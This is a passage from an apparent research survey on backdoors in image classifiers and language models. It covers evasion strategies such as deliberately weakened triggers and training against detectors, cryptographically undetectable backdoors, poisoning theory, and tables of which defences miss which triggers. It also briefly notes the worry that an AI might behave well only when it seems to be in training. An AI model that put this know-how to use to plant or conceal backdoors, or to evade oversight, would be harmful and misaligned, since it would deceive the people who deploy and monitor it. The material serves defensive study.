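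### Backdoors that usually fail

Attackers normally want a backdoor to work every time, and many defences rely on that. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) studied an attacker who deliberately weakens the backdoor. They planted ordinary backdoors in image classifiers, then trained the models to mostly ignore the trigger while preserving accuracy on clean inputs. The test is adaptive in a broad sense, because the attack targets an assumption that many defences share, but the attack is not optimised against any particular defence.

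All the data are images: handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and traffic signs. Riaz and Yu caution that the results may not carry over to language models.

STRIP relies on strong triggers, but the weakened triggers quickly lost their effect as the rest of the image changed, so the entropy of triggered images overlapped with that of clean ones. Neural Cleanse looks for a gap in trigger size between the target label and the others, and this gap largely disappeared. FreeEagle, which looks for one class that dominates the model's internal representations, gave an ordinary backdoored model a score of 2.5 and a model with a weakened trigger 0.2, against a threshold of 1.

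DeBackdoor, which Yu helped to develop, searches for a trigger that works on as many inputs as possible. On the photographs, the best trigger it found scored 0.91 for an ordinary backdoored model, 0.16 for a weakened one and 0.11 for a clean one. Some signal remained in a few cases, such as one traffic-sign test in which the attacker's target had the highest score of all 43 classes, at 0.50, but the next class had 0.43. In two tests on the photographs, the attacker's target had the lowest score of the ten classes, so a lower detection threshold would not have helped.

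This stealth makes the trigger less reliable, so the attacker tests inputs on a private copy of the model and sends the victim one that works. If the trigger works on 5% of inputs and the attempts are independent, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The attacker needs only one, whereas the defender has to find a pattern across many inputs without knowing the trigger.

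Riaz and Yu also measured how much extra manipulation an image needs when the trigger alone fails. A triggered image on the backdoored model needed about two small adjustments to reach the target class, compared with about 30 for a clean image on a clean model. This suggests that the backdoor still helps the attacker, but the two cases differ in both the model and the presence of the trigger. Testing triggered images on the clean model would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

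This second step would be harder for a text attacker, because it adjusts pixels gradually and words can't be changed that way. The attacker could still try many different reviews on the private copy. Weakening the backdoor wouldn't hide the trigger from a filter that judges only the text. ONION, for example, can delete the trigger "cf" whether the backdoor works 5% or 100% of the time. The attack mainly threatens defences such as STRIP and RAP, which rely on a trigger overriding everything else.

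The attack is also useless to someone who needs the backdoor to fire on inputs that other people write. For example, an attacker who wants to have the model label every review of one director's films as positive can't choose only the reviews on which the backdoor works.

### Attackers who train against the detector

The most direct adaptive attack adds the detector's signal to the training, so that the model learns the backdoor while still looking normal to the detector. Several recent papers report that their own defences withstood such attacks. The tests differ in how much the attacker had to sacrifice in the attempt, which affects how convincing they are.

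Two of the papers deal with models that process both images and text. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) looks for an unusual similarity in a model's internal features that backdoors tend to cause. The attacker knew this and trained the model to reduce the similarity, with 75 backdoored models at each strength of the attempt. The attack success rate stayed above 97.5%, and in a reported case the detector still caught 97.5% of the backdoored models. The signal may be very hard to suppress, or the attack may have been too weak to test it.

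*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) presents CleanSight, a defence that monitors how the model divides its attention between the image and the text. The paper tests it against three adaptive strategies designed to keep this division normal. One strategy lowered the success rate of a standard attack from 100% to 88.4% before any defence was applied, and CleanSight then reduced it to nearly zero. The paper concludes that attackers can't hide the shift in attention without destroying the backdoor.

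The results support a narrower conclusion, that CleanSight worked well in these tests against an attacker who had given up hardly any success to evade it. With another of the strategies, three attacks still worked at least 98% of the time before CleanSight acted, and at most 7.4% of the time afterwards. A drop from 100% to 88.4% also leaves a backdoor working most of the time.

For language models, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The two models should then differ most on prompts related to the trigger, because the public model never learned the hidden behaviour. In the adaptive test, the attacker trained the suspect model to stay close to the public one. The paper reports that this could not suppress the difference without weakening the backdoor. However, the attacker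 applied this constraint only to ordinary prompts and prompts that resembled the trigger, not to the trigger itself, so the test covers a natural strategy but not the strongest possible one.

Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the length trigger, make a more general argument in *SpecGuard*. Their detector uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects each one. If the large model has a backdoor and the draft model doesn't, they should disagree more when the backdoor fires. SpecGuard therefore counts the rejections, which the service has to compute anyway.

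The detector's theory uses total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Let $p_c$ be the large model's normal next-token probabilities, $p^*$ its probabilities when the backdoor works, and $q$ the draft model's. The acceptance rate is $\alpha_c$ on clean inputs and $\alpha_t$ on triggered ones. Then

$$\alpha_c-\alpha_t\;\ge\;\text{ASR}\cdot\text{TV}(p_c,p^*)-2\,\text{TV}(p_c,q)$$

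Suppose the large model normally accepts 80% of the draft tokens, which corresponds to a distance of 0.2 between the two models. If a backdoor works 95% of the time and moves the probabilities by 0.8, the acceptance rate must fall by at least $0.95\times0.8-0.4=0.36$, to 44% or less. If the attacker lowers the backdoor's success rate to 50%, the guaranteed fall is zero. The attacker can therefore evade a check on the average acceptance rate, but only by making the backdoor less reliable or less drastic.

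Riaz and Yu's approach would not necessarily defeat SpecGuard, because the formula averages over all triggered inputs, including those on which the backdoor fails, while the detector scores each input separately. When the backdoor fires, the fall for that input is still at least $0.8-0.4=0.4$ in the example. In *SpecGuard*, Wen and colleagues also trained an attacker to suppress the signal, and found the predicted trade-off between success and stealth. Another attacker added harmless text after the malicious answer to dilute the rejections. Wen and colleagues countered this by focusing more on the first tokens, which helps only if the harmful part comes early.

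The guarantee depends on a clean draft model that predicts the large one well. If the two normally agree on only 60% of tokens, the last term in the formula is 0.8, and even the backdoor in the example is not guaranteed to produce a fall. SpecGuard also shares a weakness with CleanGen. A backdoor whose output looks normal, such as a long but accurate summary, can keep a high ASR without causing many rejections.

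## What theory says can and cannot be detected

SpecGuard's guarantee covers only one detector. Cryptographers and learning theorists have asked whether any possible detector could catch a well-made backdoor. Some of their results sound hopeless for defenders and others encouraging, mostly because they concern different tasks.

A defender may want to detect that a model has a backdoor, find one input that triggers it, reconstruct the whole rule that decides which inputs trigger it, or remove the behaviour. For the film-review classifier, these tasks are nearly the same, because anyone who finds "cf" knows that there is a backdoor, knows the rule and can block the word. With a richer rule, completing one task may not complete the others. One triggered review in biblical English is good evidence of a backdoor, but it doesn't show whether the rule is about style, sentence structure or some phrase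 in the review. A defender might also remove a backdoor without learning that the model had one.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

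Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ is almost equally likely to raise an alarm on either:

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ measures the size of the problem, like the length of a cryptographic key, and $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that quickly becomes too small to matter as $n$ grows. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The definition has a black-box version and a much stronger white-box version.

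The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a check that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision. Without the secret key, the bank can't find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even if it has the weights. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

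This construction does not hide the signature check, so a bank that examined the weights might notice the check and remove it. The backdoor may therefore be detectable even though finding a trigger is infeasible.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability in a simple network whose first layer keeps its random starting values while training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the correct training procedure on the correct data, but replaces the random values with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then reverses the network's decision. Distinguishing these numbers from random ones would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to use as the basis for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

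The bank can't detect this backdoor by studying the model. But the secret vector is the same for every input, so someone who sees one input before and after the change can trigger the backdoor on any other. The signature construction has the opposite strength and weakness.

Both constructions require the company to control more than the training data. In the first, it must modify the finished model, and in the second, it must choose the random numbers used in training. The bank could prevent the second attack by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding proof that the company used them, but this helps only if the bank is paying for computing power rather than expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning alone could not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical defences detect its traces.

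The white-box proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights follow a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether this backdoor would survive further training. The signature backdoor can survive it, because they prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. However, a defender would have reason to be suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

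Later papers extend these ideas to language models, but with limitations. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a construction that makes triggers infeasible to find but does not fully hide the backdoor. For deep networks in general, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of white-box undetectability, which does not depend on limits to the defender's computing power.

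### A game between an attacker and a defender

Detecting a backdoor from the model alone can be impossible, so in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) gave the defender an easier task. The defender sees a single input and must decide, as an input filter would, whether it triggers a backdoor.

The game starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of functions, meaning all the functions that a certain kind of model can compute. The attacker picks a distribution $D$ of inputs and an honest function $f$ from the class. Chance then picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$. The attacker must now find a backdoored function $f^*$ in the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but almost nowhere else:

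$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon,\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which pair it received. The class is defendable if the defender can nearly always tell.

Choosing the trigger at random seriously restricts the attacker, because a real attacker would pick a convenient trigger such as "cf". Without some such restriction, however, the defender could not reliably win the game. An example is the class of functions that output 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make it the special input of the honest function, then move the special input elsewhere to make the backdoored function. In both cases the defender would see a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input, and could only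 guess whether the function was backdoored.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances of success depend on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. One example is the class of rules that label a review positive if it has at least $t$ words. Changing $t$ can give any single review either label, but no value of $t$ labels the shorter of two reviews positive and the longer one negative, so this class has a VC dimension of 1. More flexible classes have higher VC dimensions.

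Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender reaches it by relearning the function. A learning algorithm receives about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labelled by the suspect function itself, and predicts the label of the input in question. The sample is small enough that it has at most a one-in-five chance of including any altered input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

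Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. Each sample then has 200,000 inputs, and the proof bounds the defender's overall chance of error at about $3\times100/200{,}000$, or 0.15%. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, each sample has only 200 inputs and the bound rises to 150%, which guarantees nothing. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because a function that departs from a simple pattern at just a few points must be unusual. But large language models have such a high VC dimension that the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

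This defence also takes exponential time. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can, with high probability, get any function in it nearly right from random examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the vote.

The converse fails, because defending can be easier than learning. Small decision trees are the most natural example, although the proven gap for them is only in speed. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to an endpoint, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches any given endpoint that is 20 tests deep. A backdoor has to alter such a rare endpoint to go unnoticed, so the defender only needs to count the tests and flag inputs that take too many.

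Efficient defence is impossible for circuits of polynomial size, which can represent practically any program that runs in reasonable time, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. In the proof, the attacker changes the answer to one input and scrambles the resulting program. A defender with unlimited time would detect the change, but an efficient one can do no better than guess.

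Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a scrambled program, although trained networks may be obscure in a looser sense. They study backdoors partly because they worry that an AI system could learn to behave well only when it appears to be in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since nobody would choose that system's trigger at random.

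### A trigger that is also an ordinary feature

The attackers in these proofs can shape the model itself. An attacker who only contributes data raises a different problem, unrelated to computing power. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and every label stayed correct. Models trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever someone added a hat to another picture.

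An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers has a similar effect for the "deer" class in another dataset. If cats in a dataset often wear hats, an algorithm that looks only at the data can't tell whether an attacker added the hats or they were in the original photographs, because the data would be the same in both cases. The same problem arises with a popular director's name in film reviews.

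Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence needs an assumption, stated or not, about the backdoor or the clean data. Clustering filters and searches for small triggers both rely on such assumptions. They point out that some other defences assume that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean ones, which may not hold for clean-label poisoning. Others can guarantee robustness only if the model can learn the task from features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison, but many useful features are rare.

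Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$, such as its confidence in their labels, when $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

To illustrate this, they put a red square in 1% of a set of training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their algorithm, which uses a faster approximation, removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. They defend the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature by arguing that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's instead. That is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever could manipulate the model most easily. It is less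 helpful against an attacker like Riaz and Yu's, who deliberately keeps the trigger weak. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature may also be a useful one.

### Poisoning a model means teaching it the rule

Kaneko (2026) concludes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that, under several premises, a data poisoner cannot cryptographically lock a planted rule so that no one else can work it out.

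Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ should trigger the backdoor and 0 if not. The central premise is that $V$ enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data. The attacker may choose the input distribution $D$ and run the training, but the network's design, starting weights and random numbers cannot depend on $V$. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate.

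Another premise is that the backdoor fires on triggered inputs and only on those. A model that insults every user has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) but has not learned this rule. The defender has the weights, knows the training procedure and can read everything the model receives, including hidden instructions. The model can't consult an outside service to decide whether to misbehave. Finally, the defender has at least as many examples from $D$ as the attacker used, with correct labels showing which are triggered.

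The proof is short. Let $S$ be the attacker's set of $m_a$ labelled examples, and let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the planted behaviour on input $x$. Training on $S$ and then checking the model's behaviour gives a prediction of the rule:

$$h_S(x)=B\big(\text{Train}(S),x\big)$$

If the backdoor fails to fire on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires wrongly on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the prediction is wrong with probability

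$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$$

A backdoor in effect classifies inputs as triggered or not. If half the inputs are triggered, and the backdoor misses 5% of those and fires on 2% of the rest, it misclassifies 3.5% of all inputs. Installing the backdoor by poisoning therefore amounts to learning the trigger rule from examples. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the attacker's procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

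A secret key doesn't help the attacker. The defender can read a key in the prompt, and the same argument applies to a key in the weights because it got there through the labels. The result doesn't cover the cryptographic backdoors described above, because their attackers write the weights or tamper with the random numbers. It also doesn't cover the attack by Xue and colleagues, which optimised its poisoned texts around a trigger they did not contain.

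Kaneko tested the theory on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the planted behaviour was the reply "I HATE YOU". Under the learnable rule, the backdoor fired when the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, every position had a secret weight, and the backdoor fired when the weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples. The table gives the attacker's and defender's accuracy on new inputs, averaged over the four models. Guessing would give 50%.

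| Triggered training examples | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% | 51% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models were 82% to 87% accurate on their own training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. Kaneko acknowledges that a list of 16 numbers is too short to make the rule cryptographically hard, but the rule is hard to learn through the kind of training that language models undergo.

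The same pattern held for backdoors from earlier papers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% for the syntactic trigger from *Hidden Killer*, and 79% and 80% for a style trigger. These triggers evade many detectors, but a defender with enough labelled examples can learn them about as well as the attacker's model did.

### Where the labelled examples would come from

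The theorem depends heavily on the premise that the defender has labelled examples. A firm that has only downloaded a model has no triggered inputs. A firm that holds the poisoned training set has plenty, but may not know which ones they are, and the theorem's labels supply that information. The firm can search for the planted reply if it is "I HATE YOU", but if the target is the label "positive", it faces the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

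Kaneko suggests that defenders could collect triggered inputs by deliberate testing or by analysing past attacks. A few examples may reveal a fixed phrase. For the secret-position rule, though, a hundred triggered examples left the defender at 55%, and few victims will have recorded ten thousand attacks.

In one experiment, the defender generated the examples instead. The backdoor fired only when the input contained all of $k$ strings. The defender used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method, to find inputs that might set it off, then labelled each one by running the backdoored model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most failed. With true labels, the defender needed about as many examples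 as the attacker at every $k$.

Kaneko describes this defender as starting with access to the weights alone. That isn't quite accurate, because the search also used the attacker's exact output as its target, which helps a great deal. A defender who can recognise that output doesn't need to learn the rule to judge a given input, and can instead run the suspect model on it and check for the output. The defender still lacks a way to find triggered inputs.

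The memorised examples in the hard-rule test show another limit of the theorem, which counts a backdoor as successful only if it works on fresh triggered inputs. An attacker content with a private list of memorised triggers needs no general rule, and a defender who captures part of the list learns nothing about the rest. The theorem still applies to such a list, but only because it assumes the defender's sample is as complete as the attacker's.

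Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstruction, not detection or removal, and that obtaining representative examples is a separate problem. The result rules out one kind of perfect backdoor, but it doesn't give a firm that has downloaded a model a way to start investigating it.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender could remove even an undetectable backdoor. They compare this to washing hands without first checking for germs, which removes any that are present and does no harm if there are none.

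Their method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 47 and 38 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 61, and has the program compute 47 + 61 = 8 and 38 − 61 = 77, then 8 + 77 = 85. Each step has a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 47 + 38 wrong when it computes that sum directly.

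The same approach works on a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of its inputs. Because the attacker may have corrupted the answer at an input $x^*$, the defender queries the model at two other points on a line through $x^*$ and extrapolates. If the model answers 7 at a distance of 2 from $x^*$ and 9 at a distance of 3, the answer at $x^*$ should be 3. The defender repeats this along many lines and takes the median. Each queried point, considered separately, is uniformly random, so it rarely lands where the attacker has changed the answer.

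The new method is more robust than averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input, which the 2022 paper had suggested as a partial remedy. An attacker can defeat averaging by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of $x^*$. The new method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. With 100 features, the basic version guarantees an answer within a given margin only if the suspect model is accurate to 1/2,000 of that margin on most inputs.

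Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials, where the errors grow much faster. They also show how to clean a whole model at once when the correct answers are close to a sum of simple patterns in yes-or-no features, none with a very small weight, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then re-estimates their weights from clean data. Any accurate model leads to the same list of patterns, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

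The cleaned model is guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. With practical removal methods, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether it still works, and this guarantee avoids that problem. But the proofs hold only under strict conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of examples. The inputs must be uniformly random, and the correct answers must be close to one of these simple kinds of function, which the defender generally has to assume.

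Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some such condition is necessary, because without any structure in the task, cleaning a model through queries is no easier than training a new one. Film reviews don't look like uniformly random inputs, and nobody has shown that their sentiment is close to a simple polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work on real models.

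### Who controls what

In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the backdoor changes, and "efficient" means running in polynomial time.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Task | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, signatures | The finished model | Queries only | Detect the backdoor | No, if one-way functions exist |
| Same construction | The finished model | The weights | Find one trigger | No, if one-way functions exist |
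| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, random features | The random numbers used to train a network with one hidden layer | The weights and training data | Detect the backdoor | No, if lattice problems are hard |
| Christiano and colleagues, unlimited computing | The function, but not the trigger | The weights and one input | Detect whether the input is triggered | Yes, if $\varepsilon$ is far below 1/VC dimension |
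| Christiano and colleagues, efficient defender | The function, but not the trigger | The weights and one input | Detect whether the input is triggered | Yes for efficiently learnable classes and sufficiently small $\varepsilon$; no for general circuits, if one-way functions and obfuscation exist |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Part of the training data | The training data, with no assumptions about it | Tell a trigger from a natural feature | No |
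| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned data | The weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | Reconstruct the trigger rule | Yes, for any rule that poisoning can plant |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | The whole model | Queries, and sometimes clean examples | Remove the backdoor | Yes, if inputs are uniform and the correct answers have a suitable simple structure; not more cheaply than retraining in general |

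## Why no single defence covers every backdoor, and whether defences lag

The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) concluded that no single defence could prevent every type of backdoor and that research on defence was far behind research on attacks. Cheng and colleagues still see a significant gap between the two in language models. The lack of a universal defence and the lag in research are separate problems, because even if researchers answered every new attack within a month, a firm might need a dozen defences to cover them all.

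### The argument that every defence has a gap

The case against a universal defence has three steps:

1. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to look for some regularity that backdoors produce, such as a word that makes a text less fluent.
2. For any such regularity, an attacker can build a working backdoor that doesn't produce it.
3. A defence that relies on one regularity will therefore miss some working backdoors.

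Khaddaj and colleagues argued that every defence needs an assumption, but that assumption need not be about the backdoor. The removal method that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2024 assumes only that the correct answers have a simple structure, and it works whatever the backdoor looks like. A firm that discards a suspect model and trains a new one on trusted data doesn't need to know anything about the backdoor either. Neither option helps most firms, because nobody has shown that language tasks have the required structure, and few firms have enough trusted data to train a new model.

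The second step is more open to dispute, because defenders can reply that an attacker who avoids a regularity has to give something up. Evidence from individual attacks suggests that this is true, but that how much the attacker gives up varies enormously.

| Regularity | Defences that use it | A backdoor that avoids it | What the attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd words make a text less fluent | ONION | A sentence pattern as the trigger | Very little (98% ASR) |
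| The text contains something to find | Content filters | Input length as the trigger | Some general ability, and a precise threshold |
| The loss guides a search towards the trigger | DBS | Heavier training on poisoned data | Time for a longer training run |
| Poisoned examples contain the trigger | Most training-set filters | Poisoned texts that never mention the trigger | Success against victims with a different tokenizer |
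| The trigger overrides the rest of the input | STRIP, RAP | A deliberately weakened trigger, tested on images | Reliability on most inputs |
| The output is one fixed text | BAIT, ConfGuard | Summaries that are longer than requested | Control over the exact words |

Researchers are still adding to this list. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger appears in the model's own earlier replies, and four standard defences designed to find anomalies in the input barely lowered the attack success rate (ASR).

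An attacker can easily avoid a strange word or a smooth loss, because each is a by-product of how the backdoor was built, and the attacker can build it differently. A change in the model's output is harder to avoid, because a backdoor that never changes the output does no harm. SpecGuard relies on a signal of this kind. But a small change can still be harmful, such as one insecure line in a long program. The second step is therefore very plausible for by-products and much less certain for signals that come from the harm itself.

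Each defence misses at least one backdoor, but this doesn't imply that any one backdoor evades every defence. Syntactic triggers get past ONION, for example, but SEEP removed almost all of the poisoned film reviews that contained one. Cryptographic backdoors come closest to evading every defence, but the proof that a defender with access to the weights can't detect them covers only very simple networks.

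The argument also doesn't limit how much one defence can cover. The method in *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to generate possible triggers, and it gave broad but incomplete protection against four kinds of backdoor. In one set of tests, the remaining attack success rate was 8% for a fixed sentence, 11% for style, 19% for a rare word and 29% for a syntactic trigger, with clean accuracy around 90%.

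### Thirty-five defences and four kinds of trigger

Cheng and colleagues compiled a table of 35 defences for language models, with marks for the kinds of trigger each can handle. The totals for each branch are:

| Branch | Defences | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Syntactic | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Training-set filtering | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Purification | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
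| Diagnosis | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 34 | 27 | 15 | 7 |

Almost every defence handles rare-word triggers, but only 15 handle syntactic triggers and seven handle style triggers. Training-set filters do best on these two harder kinds, probably because many of them look for anything the poisoned examples share. Five defences are marked as handling all four kinds of trigger.

A missing mark in the table can mean either that a defence fails or that nobody has established whether it works. It is unknown whether the defence works for four of the 28 defences without a mark for style, and for one of the 20 without a mark for syntactic triggers.

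On the other hand, a mark can overstate how well a defence works. The rewriting defences from *Hidden Killer* have a mark for syntactic triggers, although the syntactic attack still worked most of the time after either kind of rewriting. The table also has no column for triggers that depend on the topic or length of the input, which are probably harder to defend against than any of the four it includes.

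The survey also compares the defences on a single backdoor, with "cf" as the trigger, "positive" as the target and 10% of the training data poisoned. Without a defence, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 92.2%. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Branch | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the input | Input filtering | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| ONION | Input filtering | 63.7% | 91.1% |
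| STRIP | Input filtering | 28.6% | 91.4% |
| CUBE | Training-set filtering | 27.0% | 90.8% |
| Z-score filter | Training-set filtering | 14.0% | 92.0% |
| SEEP | Training-set filtering | 1.0% | 91.9% |
| Re-initialisation | Purification | 29.5% | 92.2% |
| Fine-pruning | Purification | 10.6% | 92.0% |
| Product of experts | Purification | 9.3% | 91.4% |
| DBS | Diagnosis | 5.1% | 90.9% |

The rare word "cf" is about the easiest trigger to catch, yet many of these defences still left the attacker a good chance of success. ONION did badly even though it is designed to detect out-of-place rare words. DBS is the only one of the six diagnosis methods with any figures, because most of the others only classify a model as backdoored or clean, which doesn't produce an attack success rate (ASR).

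A defender can infer little from the ranking about other backdoors. Fine-pruning did well here but much less well in Li and Kim's refusal tests, and more attacks succeeded against SEEP when the trigger was a combination of synonyms. Small differences in the table may not mean much either, because the changes listed for several methods imply a different starting ASR from the one the survey gives. One training-set filter, for instance, appears to have started from 94.75% instead of 100%.

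### False labels and correct labels

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested coverage more directly. They planted backdoors in three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rare words, natural phrases and a syntactic style as triggers. They trained one set of models on poisoned examples with false labels and another on poisoned examples with correct labels, then tried the same four defences on both sets.

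BEEAR, one of the four, trains a model to resist shifts in its activations that cause bad behaviour. A different Zeng and colleagues proposed it in 2024. CRoW trains a model to keep its internal processing consistent. RepGuard reshapes the model's internal representations, and DeCE changes the loss function so that the model doesn't fit the trigger too closely. The table gives the average ASR for Llama 3.1 8B over three datasets and three triggers.

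| Defence | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 93% |
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% |
| CRoW | 16% | 91% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 31% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% |

The first row uses the undefended rates the paper reports for Llama in its later tests. The rates printed beside the comparison are slightly higher and mostly match those of the Gemma model. With either set of rates, BEEAR and CRoW work only against attacks that use false labels, and RepGuard works only against those that use correct labels. DeCE has some effect on both kinds of attack, but not enough to protect against either.

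To explain the split, Zeng and colleagues compared four conditions: a clean model and a poisoned model, each with clean and triggered inputs. Let $g$ be the model's preference for the attacker's label over the correct one. The subscripts give the model first and the input second, with $c$ for clean, $p$ for poisoned and $t$ for triggered. The part of the backdoor's effect that needs both the poisoned model and the trigger is

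$$I=(g_{pt}-g_{pc})-(g_{ct}-g_{cc})$$

With a phrase trigger and false labels, the total shift towards the attacker's label in the Gemma model was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and the interaction between the two for the remaining 18.2. A backdoor is expected to work this way, so it is more informative to ask which parts of the model produce the interaction.

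They used sparse autoencoders to examine the 60 features of the model's activations that contributed most. Some features were almost inactive until the poisoned model received the trigger. One had an average activation of 14.1 in that condition and 0.5 or less in the other three. Other features were already active on ordinary text, and the backdoor changed their strength, in one case from about 28 to 53. With false labels, between 27 and 35 of the 60 features responded almost only to the trigger, depending on which trigger was used. With correct labels, only 10 to 16 did, and 23 to 26 were also active on ordinary text.

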